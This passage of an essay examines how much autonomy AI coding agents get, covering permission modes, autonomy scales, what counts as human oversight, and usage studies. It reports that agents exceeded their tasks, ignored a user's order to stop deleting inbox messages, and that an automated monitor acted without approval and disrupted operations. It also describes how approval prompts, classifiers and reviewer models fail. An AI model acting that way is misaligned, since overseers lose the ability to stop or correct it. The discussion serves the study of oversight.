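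Mirsky's scale is hard to apply even to simpler tools. The grammar checker at level 1 changes text only if the user approves. The paper later places autocorrect at level 1 too, although autocorrect changes text without approval.

### What current modes permit

The names of these modes are a poor guide because they change quickly. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) listed Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot as the permission levels for Copilot in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. By November, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* listed Manual, Assisted and Allow all, and described Autopilot as an agent mode instead of a permission level.

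The table below matches documented modes to the five user roles. Feng and colleagues put code completion at level 1. The other placements are inferences from the makers' documentation, dated between March and November 2026.

| Way of working | Example | What the tool may do without a person's approval | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Copilot suggestions | Suggest text, but not insert it | 1 |
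| Ask before acting | Claude Code, Manual | Read files | 1 to 3 |
| Plan approval | Claude Code, plan mode | Read files and run exploratory commands that the classifier allows | 2 or 3 |
| Auto-approve edits | Claude Code, `acceptEdits` | Also edit, move and delete files in the project folder | 3 or 4 |
| Work freely inside a boundary | Codex, Auto preset | Edit files and run commands in the project folder, without internet access | 4 |
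| Review by a second model | Claude Code, auto mode | Anything the classifier doesn't block | 4 |
| Auto-approve everything | VS Code, Allow all | Make any tool call | 4 |
| Autopilot | VS Code, Autopilot | Make any tool call and answer its own questions | Nearly 5 |
| Background session | Copilot cloud agent | Research, plan and change code on a branch | 3 or 4 |
| Unattended run | Claude Code, `dontAsk` | Read files and take actions from a list approved in advance | Nearly 5 |

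Ask-before-acting is the hardest to assign to a level. Feng and colleagues give an agent that must consult its user before each action as an example of low autonomy, and their level 1 requires approval before actions. But at level 1 the user also does the planning, which the model usually does in Manual mode.

The level of autonomy can change with how the user responds to a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model explores the project and proposes a plan, and in normal use the harness blocks edits until the user accepts it. She can tell the model what to change, which makes her a consultant, or press Ctrl+G and rewrite the plan in her own text editor, which makes her a collaborator. When she accepts the plan, she also chooses whether to approve each edit or let the tool continue in auto mode.

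Products that use a second model as reviewer differ in which actions it reviews and what happens when it doesn't approve one. In VS Code's Assisted mode, Microsoft says, any action the reviewing model doesn't approve goes to the user. Claude Code's classifier blocks the action and the model tries another way, so the user is notified but usually not asked to decide. Codex's reviewer checks only requests that would otherwise have gone to the user, such as leaving the sandbox. OpenAI says actions inside the sandbox continue without this check. "AI-reviewed" can therefore mean that a model checks nearly every command or only the few that would otherwise need the user's approval.

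The user of GitHub's background tool, now named Copilot cloud agent, can type new instructions while it runs, so she is more than an observer. Since March 2026 the tool has also been able to work on a branch without opening a pull request, as GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains. She can then read the changes and ask for more before her colleagues get a review request.

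A script can also start Claude Code with nobody present, for example to run a project's tests. In `dontAsk` mode, the harness blocks any action that would normally need a permission prompt, unless someone approved it in advance. In auto mode, an unattended session has nobody to ask, and Anthropic says that after repeated blocks the action still doesn't run and the model keeps working. Starting either session on a timer would not change what it may do. An unattended run in `dontAsk` mode may be more autonomous than an interactive session yet be able to do much less.

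Autonomy is also harder to classify when agents direct other agents. Claude Code's main agent can give part of a task to a subagent, another instance of a model with its own instructions. In auto mode, the classifier checks the subagent's task before it starts, its actions while it works and its full history at the end. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI, so the subagent's user is the main agent. By this definition, a subagent that constantly consults the main agent has low autonomy, even if no person has contact with either agent until the work is done. Human supervision therefore has to be assessed separately from the subagent's level of autonomy.

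### Problems with the five roles

In June 2025, Feng and colleagues gave each example product a single level, putting GitHub's Copilot agent at level 3 and Devin at level 4. The table above shows why a level now describes part of a session better than a whole product, and perhaps always did. Claude Code spans most of the scale by itself, and one bug fix can begin with a plan that the programmer edits, continue in auto mode and end with her rewriting a test by hand.

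The scale's first author has since co-written a paper on this problem, *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026). Its survey of 21 engineers found that the same person may want strict control over some files or actions and much less over others, and that preferences also vary with the risk and the stage of the work. The paper's coding agent, also called Hedwig, learns from its user's decisions when to check in. Three refusals on one file make it more cautious there, and five approvals on another make it less so.

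In a small test with 11 file changes and an invented cautious developer, a language model judged that four changes needed the developer's attention. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others that didn't need it. Claude Code, with the developer's preferences written in its instruction file, stopped for two of the four. With an invented permissive developer, no stops were needed; Hedwig stopped four times and Claude Code never did. Shukla and colleagues gave Claude Code its rules as instructions to the model, not as permission rules that the harness enforces, so the result is better evidence against relying on written instructions than against fixed settings in general.

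The five roles also combine kinds of involvement that products separate. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* says that Bypass Approvals removed the requests to approve tool calls, but the agent still stopped if it had a question that required a decision. A user of this setting approves nothing but still gives advice, so she loses the level 4 role and keeps part of the level 3 role. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model asks fewer questions of its own accord, but certain actions can still produce a prompt, so neither setting is simply one step above the other.

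Level 5 is too strict to describe most unsupervised sessions. A user who starts Autopilot and goes home is an observer at most, but level 5 allows her no controls except an off switch, and VS Code lets her change the permission level at any time. Shneiderman (2020) avoids this problem by grading automation and human control separately, and aims for high levels of both. Under that approach, a tool could run for hours without a prompt and still leave its user with considerable control, if she could redirect it at any moment and undo what it had done. The five roles can't easily represent that combination, because each increase in autonomy also reduces user involvement.

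Feng and colleagues' proposed test for assigning levels has a more basic difficulty. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a user joins in, at first only approving or rejecting actions and then getting more involved until the agent reaches the target, and the amount of help it needed determines its level.

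This measures self-sufficiency at least as much as self-directedness. A more capable model could move an agent to a higher level with no change to its design, although the paper's central claim is that capability and autonomy are separate. In the permission-switch case, a capable tool in Manual mode would fail the first round because nobody clicked "allow", then pass as soon as someone did. It would probably be rated level 4, even though the paper describes an agent that consults its user before every action as having low autonomy.

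People also find the roles hard to use. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a study of developers who use coding agents, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) first drafted their survey questions about autonomy in terms of the five roles, but pilot participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret. Only three people were in the pilot, so this is weak evidence about developers in general, but the names do invite confusion. A programmer who clicks "allow" on every command would naturally call herself an approver, but that role is the second-highest level of autonomy, and she is supervising about as closely as the tool permits.

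Wu and colleagues replaced the roles with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. The scale is quicker to answer and lets a developer rate testing and planning separately. But a developer who answers 4 may have turned off the approval prompts and read every line of the result, or she may have approved each command and merged the code unread.

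## What counts as a human in the loop

Both of those developers can say they have a human in the loop. The phrase usually means that a person must make some decision before the system's work takes effect. The definition doesn't specify which decision, or how much thought the person must give it.

It also leaves open what "takes effect" refers to. A fix for the empty-search bug affects nobody else until someone merges it, so a person who reads the finished fix can still stop it. But a command takes effect when the harness runs it. If the model deletes the wrong folder or sends a password to a website, the finished code may show no sign of it. So the developer who turned off the prompts and read every line was in the loop for the code but not for the commands.

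### Where a person can decide

Every coding task starts with someone setting a goal, even if an agent on a timer does the work months later. That person can also set limits in advance. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and counted such preparation as a form of oversight. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings.

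A person can next step in when the agent has a plan but hasn't started work. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers use agents between August and October 2025. The 11 whose tasks went beyond debugging all controlled the design, mostly by writing the plan themselves or revising the agent's draft. Two of them had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. This let them reconsider every few steps, which they couldn't have done if they had only approved the plan at the start.

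Approving a plan does less good if the agent then departs from it. Several developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues judged the finished work largely by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it.

While the agent is working, she can refuse a single action at a permission prompt. A developer interviewed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Let the Agent Do It?* described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, normally the main drive of a Windows computer. This developer asks agents why they want to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand.

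She can also watch the agent and interrupt it. Unlike at the other points, the work goes ahead unless she acts, so strictly speaking it doesn't require her decision. The developers in the 2025 interviews rarely watched. They gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, and one found that redirecting an agent after it had gone wrong didn't work, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

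Once the agent stops, the user can review the code, and then someone decides whether to release it. On a personal project, accepting the code may also release it. In a company, one person may review a pull request and another may decide, days later, when customers get the new version. Someone can make the release decision without reading any code, by trying the software or relying on other people's reports.

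### In, on and outside the loop

*Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) distinguishes three positions a person can take. Morris, of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, starts from two loops. In the "why loop", people turn an idea into software, see how it works and revise the idea. In the "how loop", someone or something writes the code and tests that produce the software.

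A person outside the loop runs only the why loop. She says what she wants, tries the result and asks for changes, but leaves the code to the agent. Many people call this vibe coding. A person in the loop is also a gatekeeper in the how loop, for example by inspecting each line the agent writes. A person on the loop builds and adjusts the specifications, tests and instructions that guide the agent. Morris calls these the agent's harness, a term that in its narrower sense means the program that carries out tool calls.

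The difference between "in" and "on" is clearest when the agent gets something wrong. Suppose the agent fixes the empty-search crash, but the program now returns 1, the code for an error, instead of 0. A programmer in the loop corrects the line or tells the agent to. A programmer on the loop adds a test that fails unless an empty search returns 0, so the agent will catch the mistake next time. Morris recommends working on the loop because agents write code faster than people can inspect it.

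These positions describe where a person puts her effort, but not whether the work can take effect without her. Two programmers might both spend their time improving tests. If one also approves every release while the other releases anything that passes, only the first is a human in the loop in the usual sense. The second has applied her judgement in advance, which works until a case comes up that she didn't think of. Even Morris's person outside the loop may make the final decision, if she tries a program on her own computer before letting anyone else use it.

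### The user who approves everything unread

Suppose the programmer runs Claude Code in Manual mode and clicks "allow" on every prompt without reading it, then merges the code unread. The harness required her approval dozens of times, but auto-approve would have given the same result sooner.

If a user isn't paying attention to what a coding agent is doing, it seems better to say that she is in the loop but not supervising than to say that she isn't in the loop. "In the loop" then describes her position, and supervision is something she may or may not do while she is there. If being in the loop required attention, nobody could tell from a tool's design or settings whether it had a human in the loop, and the answer might change from one minute to the next as her attention wandered.

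Some developers admit that they barely check what they approve. After 18 interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 people about permission prompts. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful approval defeats the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

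The same paper cites a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. We can't tell from this whether they are careless without knowing how many requests they should have refused. If 93% of the requests were fine, a user who read every word would approve the same share.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 participants had to allow or deny every action. They allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the others.

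The participants were clearly paying some attention, since they refused unrequested actions far more often than necessary ones, but they still approved many unrequested actions. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have welcomed. Without that action, the approval rate for unrequested actions falls to 32%. But the session lasted only about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. A developer who sees one bad request in a week of harmless ones has much less reason to stay alert.

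Another group in the experiment wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. They saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them, so the comparison with the first group isn't exact. Participants reported a high sense of control under every design, including this one, which blocked the least, so that feeling is evidently poor evidence of how much control they had.

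### Conditions for real supervision

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains that this means she must be able to influence the system in ways that matter to her goals, know enough about the situation and the likely consequences of stepping in, keep her attention on the job, and intend to do it properly. A user who approves everything has causal power, because she could refuse, but she lacks either the attention or the intention that oversight requires.

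For coding tools, these requirements can take a more practical form:

- She sees what matters.
- She understands it.
- She can stop it before it takes effect.
- She sometimes does.

The last condition replaces self-control and intention because other people can't observe those directly. It is more a sign of supervision than a strict requirement. A programmer whose tool never proposes a bad edit might read every edit and never refuse one, but she would still be supervising because she would have refused a bad one. A team could test for this by slipping a bad request in among the good ones, much as Yan did. Without such a test, colleagues have little reason to rely on someone who hasn't refused or changed anything in a year of approvals.

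Permission prompts often fail the first condition. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the script. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports that the paper examines. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without prompting, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A careful user who sees only an opaque command needs a different remedy from a careless user. She needs a list of the files that the command will change, as far as anyone can predict.

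In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand the code they accept. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, apart from short extracts in some questions.

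The agent users completed more of the game in less time but did much worse on the questions. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot users, even though they started from a more complete program.

How the agent users reviewed changes seems to have affected their scores on the questions. Six of them at some point let edits through automatically by sending the next prompt, and they averaged 62%. Seven accepted changes one file at a time and averaged 78%, which was still below the chatbot group's average. Those seven had also scored higher on a quiz before the task, so their skill may explain part of the gap between the six and the seven.

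The experiment used students, one small project and GPT-4.1, which is an old model by late 2026. Half of the questions tested how well the students remembered their code, but a reviewer has the code in front of her. The results are good evidence that someone can finish a task with an agent without understanding what she has submitted, but they don't show how many faults she would miss in a review.

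The third condition is about timing. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. She could see and understand what was happening, but her rule was only an instruction to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced it. Watching is a weak safeguard when an agent can act faster than the user can read about the action, unless the user can undo it afterwards. For example, version control can restore a deleted function but can't recall a sent email.

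### What developers say they check

The survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, published in November 2026, asked the same people about both code and actions. The researchers recruited them in August and September through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed mostly suspiciously fast responses, along with duplicates and responses that failed attention checks. All 203 respondents were using coding agents at the time, half of them daily. Nearly two thirds lived in the United States.

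About half of them, 105 people, said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the less careful code reviewers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The 61% includes every developer who often approved at least one of the seven types of action without a close look. That makes it less alarming than it sounds, because a developer who approves web searches without checking them but studies every destructive command counts the same as one who studies nothing. Across the whole sample, 36% often approved internet access or connected tools without a close look, while 21% did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Wu and colleagues accept that approving without a close look can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions.

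Comparing the two groups gives little evidence that careful code reviewers are also careful when approving an agent's actions, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. A manager who knows that her team reads pull requests thoroughly shouldn't assume that anyone is reading the permission prompts. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines that changed, were less likely to approve actions without checking them for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

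Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These developers may rely on watching the agent instead, since experienced users in Claude Code's usage records both auto-approve more and interrupt more. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. But only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so many may have no record to consult if they miss something.

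The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65% of respondents). The next most common were a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changing more than the developer had asked for (51%). Only 34% selected a risky or destructive command. These are shares of developers, not interventions, so they don't show how often each problem came up.

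Permission prompts are badly suited to catching misunderstandings. Suppose the model makes an empty search list every item in the database, which isn't what the programmer wanted. Each edit and test run is harmless, so a programmer who checks only whether each action is safe will approve them all. She would do better to catch the mistake in the plan, or to say more clearly at the start what an empty search should do. When these developers step in, they are often explaining what they want, which they would sometimes have to do for a human colleague too.

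The volume of code creates a different problem for code review. In the survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

All of these figures are self-reported by volunteers who answered a survey about coding agents. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true rates of unread approval could be higher. Wu and colleagues don't claim that their sample represents developers in general.

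Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on another survey, in which LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, polled 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of these, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those same agents had written. But 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it, so many organisations must be using the agent's review in addition to a person's.

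That manual review is often shallow. When asked how well they understood the code, 58% of respondents said they grasped its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that 45% see review capacity as their biggest bottleneck. Its chief executive told Kerner that the company releases most of its own low-risk changes without human review.

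Awan (2026) tested whether agents make code review shallower by following 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, along with 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Comparing the changes in the two groups (difference-in-differences) suggests that something other than the agents' arrival was responsible. The clearest effect of the agents was that pull request descriptions grew 77% longer. Testing also improved slightly.

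The control group may have included AI-assisted code. A developer can use a coding tool on her own machine and submit the result under her own name, and a study of repository records could easily miss this. Awan's results are therefore evidence against blaming the agents that openly contribute to a project, but they don't settle whether AI tools in general have made reviewers more lenient. Either way, a person's approval of a pull request is weaker evidence of careful reading than it used to be, even in projects where no agent visibly took part.

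### An operator who could not read the code

Developers can supervise a coding agent without reading the code it writes. Three of the developers Huang and colleagues observed were working on unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily review the code. They closely watched the agent's decisions and what the program did, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra software.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator who had to work like this all the time. She had no formal training in software engineering, but she used Claude Code to build a platform that handled scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice and helped staff with their notes. The platform went into real use, and Ferris and Bonilla drew on two interviews and six months of project records to reconstruct how she controlled it.

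She described each feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach before it started coding. A second agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed the finished code. She then tried the new feature on a private copy of the platform, and nothing went live until she approved it. File permissions and the design of the system kept the coding agents away from live data. She also decided which lessons the agents could add to a rulebook that the main agent reread at the start of every session.

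Much of this is what Morris means by working on the loop. When she confirmed a bug, she had the agent fix it, look for similar bugs elsewhere and, where appropriate, add a test. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers, so she had failures recreated to see whether the tests caught them. Ferris and Bonilla compared her accumulated checks with 84 items from security standards and regulations that she hadn't consulted when compiling the checks. Her checks covered 69 of the items, though the researchers stress that this doesn't prove the platform is secure.

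Some of the checks failed without alerting anyone. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so a check that never ran couldn't lower the score. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

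She was in the loop in the usual sense of the phrase. The agents' code couldn't reach the live platform without her approval, and unlike a user who approves everything unread, she tried the software before deciding. Whether she was supervising depends on the part of the platform. She could open a scheduling page, see that it was wrong, understand why that mattered and refuse to release it. For the backups, she saw only a monitor's report, which was about something else. She had no way of seeing the fault, so her power to block a release didn't help. The faulty monitor also began its repairs without waiting for anyone's approval, so she was outside the loop altogether for those actions.

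The operator's lack of training explains only some of this. An engineer could have read every line of the platform's code without learning that an audit had stopped running the week before. The engineer might have known to try restoring a backup, the direct way to check that it works, but the operator could have done that too if someone had told her to ask for it.

Ferris and Bonilla draw four questions from the incidents, none of which requires a person to read code. Does a check measure the outcome itself, or something more convenient? Is there evidence that it ran? Do missing results show up? Can a wrong result trigger a harmful action immediately? A person who depends on software to see what is going on needs good answers to the first three to see what matters, and the fourth determines whether she can stop a mistake in time.

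The case shows that a coding agent can produce working software without a trained programmer checking its code. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of that software, because Ferris and Bonilla had no similar platform built by engineers to compare it with. They also warn that the operator's involvement in designing both the system and its controls may have made the account too favourable. The agent did not work alone, since the operator chose every feature and tried each one before patients' appointments depended on it.

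## How much autonomy coding tools are given in practice

The operator in that case study tried every feature before releasing it, but she was only one user. Several large sets of session records published in 2026 cover users more broadly, and they support the claim for ordinary use. Most people hand over a minute or so of work at a time and often correct what comes back. But they approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience, and in a small share of use the tool works for an hour or more with little human input.

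### How long the tools work before stopping

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed of these studies. It defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Sessions in which the user approved every command therefore count as agent use.

Anthropic used data from Claude Code and from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. The Claude Code records follow whole sessions, but they cover a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. The API serves thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so it examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls one at a time. Privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the material, so they had Claude estimate how complex each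 task was, how risky the action was and whether a person seemed to be involved.

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and for months it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, changed much more, rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 before falling somewhat. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of work, and people may have gone back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at their jobs.

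Two sets of records from outside Anthropic also show mostly short turns. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions collected from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from companies that share data with Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work.

| Records | Users | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
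|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Everyone using Claude Code interactively, to early 2026 | 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at its peak |
| Jellyfish Research | Companies, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source volunteers using Claude Code, to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

Jellyfish's formula counts even the shortest turn as one minute, so its higher median doesn't mean much. It also includes idle time. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another resumed every ten minutes to check something and produced no output.

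*My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a developer's overnight run of Claude Code, which built 11 features for an iPhone app. One agent acted as manager, approving the other agents' plans, having two more agents review the code, and merging the results. The run took 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of that time. After some changes to the setup, the next run produced twice as many features. Run length is therefore a poor measure of how much work a tool did. It is also a poor measure of autonomy, since faster tests would have shortened the run without giving the developer any more control.

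### Less approval, more interruption

In Anthropic's study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

This suggests that people who turn off the prompts are still paying attention. A user who approves each step can redirect the tool at the next prompt, so she rarely needs to interrupt it. If the model tries to fix the empty-search bug in the wrong file, a programmer in Manual mode can refuse the edit. With auto-approve on, she has to notice the edit on her screen and stop the tool herself.

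Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring. That is probably true of some of them, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The study plots each rate separately against experience, so it can't show whether the people who auto-approved were the ones who interrupted. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so people with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day, which is unusual. Part of the difference may be between heavy users and everyone else, rather than a change in people's habits.

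Manual approval was still the default during the study, so some new users may have clicked through prompts they never wanted. Many users now start in auto mode, so a repeat of the study would probably find much less step-by-step approval among beginners, even if they trusted the tools no more than before.

Developers make most of their corrections after the tool has stopped. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code turns but pushed back after about 46%, by correcting the result, rejecting it or reporting a failure. They pushed back about as often when the agent had written virtually all the code they kept, so even these developers were checking the results to some extent. A language model sorted the messages into categories, and people who publish their logs may not be typical. But *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a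 separate study of 11,579 sessions with Copilot and Cursor, an AI code editor, where developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and kept refining their requests.

The two studies differ on how often the tool asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. The studies covered different people and periods, and they may have defined questions differently. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Until the discrepancy is explained, users have little reason to rely on the tool to ask when it needs help.

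Experience accounts for only some of the differences between users. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about how independently their agents worked on each of 11 activities. Of the developers, 53% gave a high rating for testing and 34% for planning. But differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings and differences between activities only 2.1%, which left most of the variation unexplained. An average rating, even for a single activity, is therefore a poor guide to how much freedom a particular developer gives her agent.

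### Why people were less involved in complex tasks

On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. Human involvement was more common in calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code (87%), than in calls for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (67%).

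Anthropic offers two explanations for why people watched complex tasks less closely than simple ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the tool more freedom anyway. A third possibility is that some of the complex tasks were evaluations, in which researchers give a model a hard problem and leave it to work alone. Anthropic's classifications don't separate evaluations from real use. If evaluations are more common among complex tasks, part of the gap doesn't reflect how closely people watch their own projects.

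The 73% is a share of actions, which gives longer tasks more weight. A task with 500 tool calls has 500 chances of appearing in the sample, while a one-step edit has one. The share of tasks or customers with a human in the loop could therefore be quite different.

When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but it sometimes identified a person where there wasn't one. For example, it might count the author of a message that an agent was analysing, even though the author wasn't directing the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, and a person was probably involved in fewer than 73% of the actions as they happened. However, customers may have someone check the finished work in systems that Anthropic can't see, so people may have reviewed the work from more than 73% of the actions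 before it took effect.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. These included planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

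On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For the empty-search bug, the programmer decides that the program should print a message and return 0, and Claude decides which function to change and how. She may make few of the execution decisions even if she approves every command.

A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions in each. Claude still took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

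A typical message led to about five actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert ones, based on Claude's rating of each user's apparent expertise in the task at hand. Novice sessions also succeeded less often. On the strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests or committed code, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28–33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. At least partial success was more common, at 77% for novice sessions and 91–92% for the others. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

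This is some evidence that the person contributes to the result and isn't just present for it. But the expertise and success ratings come from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, and the strict measure of success looks for verification, so the two ratings would be somewhat correlated even if expertise didn't affect the result. A user whose session is going badly may also look less expert than she is. The gap in partial success is harder to explain away, since that measure doesn't require tests or commits.

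An accountant who had never programmed in Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce, because expertise here did not mainly mean skill at programming. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software occupations met the strict standard, compared with 29% of those by everyone else. Making software good enough for other people to use is a harder test, and Willison doubts that software made by non-specialists would pass it.

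### Whether the models could handle more

Anthropic concluded from the February study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It based this partly on the fact that the longest turns grew steadily across model releases. Anthropic argues that they should have jumped with each release if only the model's ability mattered.

Steady growth suggests that habits matter, though a sudden improvement in a model could also change use gradually, because people may need weeks to find out what the model can do. In Jellyfish's records, the 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.7 jumped above 150 minutes after the model's release, then settled near 90, within the range for the previous model. Users seem to have tested the new model's limits and then returned to something like their old habits.

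Anthropic's second piece of evidence for unused ability came from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff got better results while intervening less, but this would also happen if they gave each model as much help as it needed, leaving no ability unused.

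The study also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. As Anthropic warns, these numbers aren't comparable, because the five hours is how long a person would take and the 42 minutes is how long the tool ran. If a model can do five hours of human work in half an hour, a 42-minute turn may already involve a task longer than METR's estimate. Users might also sensibly refuse to hand over work that has an even chance of failing. Baumann and colleagues' comparison of their 55-minute figure with a newer estimate of 12 hours has the same problem.

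It would be better to also measure how long the tasks people hand over would take a person. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. Virtualization Review's *Codex study points to work's agentic AI future with some surprises* (2026) notes that a model estimated these times and that the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their queries. The figure also doesn't show whether Codex completed these requests.

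According to OpenAI's November report on its own researchers, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13% (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). The researchers already give agents a good deal of work that the agents don't finish alone, so they don't seem to be withholding much work. But the figures can't show how many of the other tasks needed a person's help and how many would have succeeded without it.

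Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the idea of an overhang, since it earns more when people use Claude more. It used the study to advise policymakers against requiring approval for every action, and a month later it introduced auto mode. The figures are fairly trustworthy, because other people's records also show that most turns are short and Anthropic published several facts that weaken its own conclusion. But the overhang is an interpretation of those figures, and it relies partly on internal success rates that outsiders can't check.

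### People who run several agents at once

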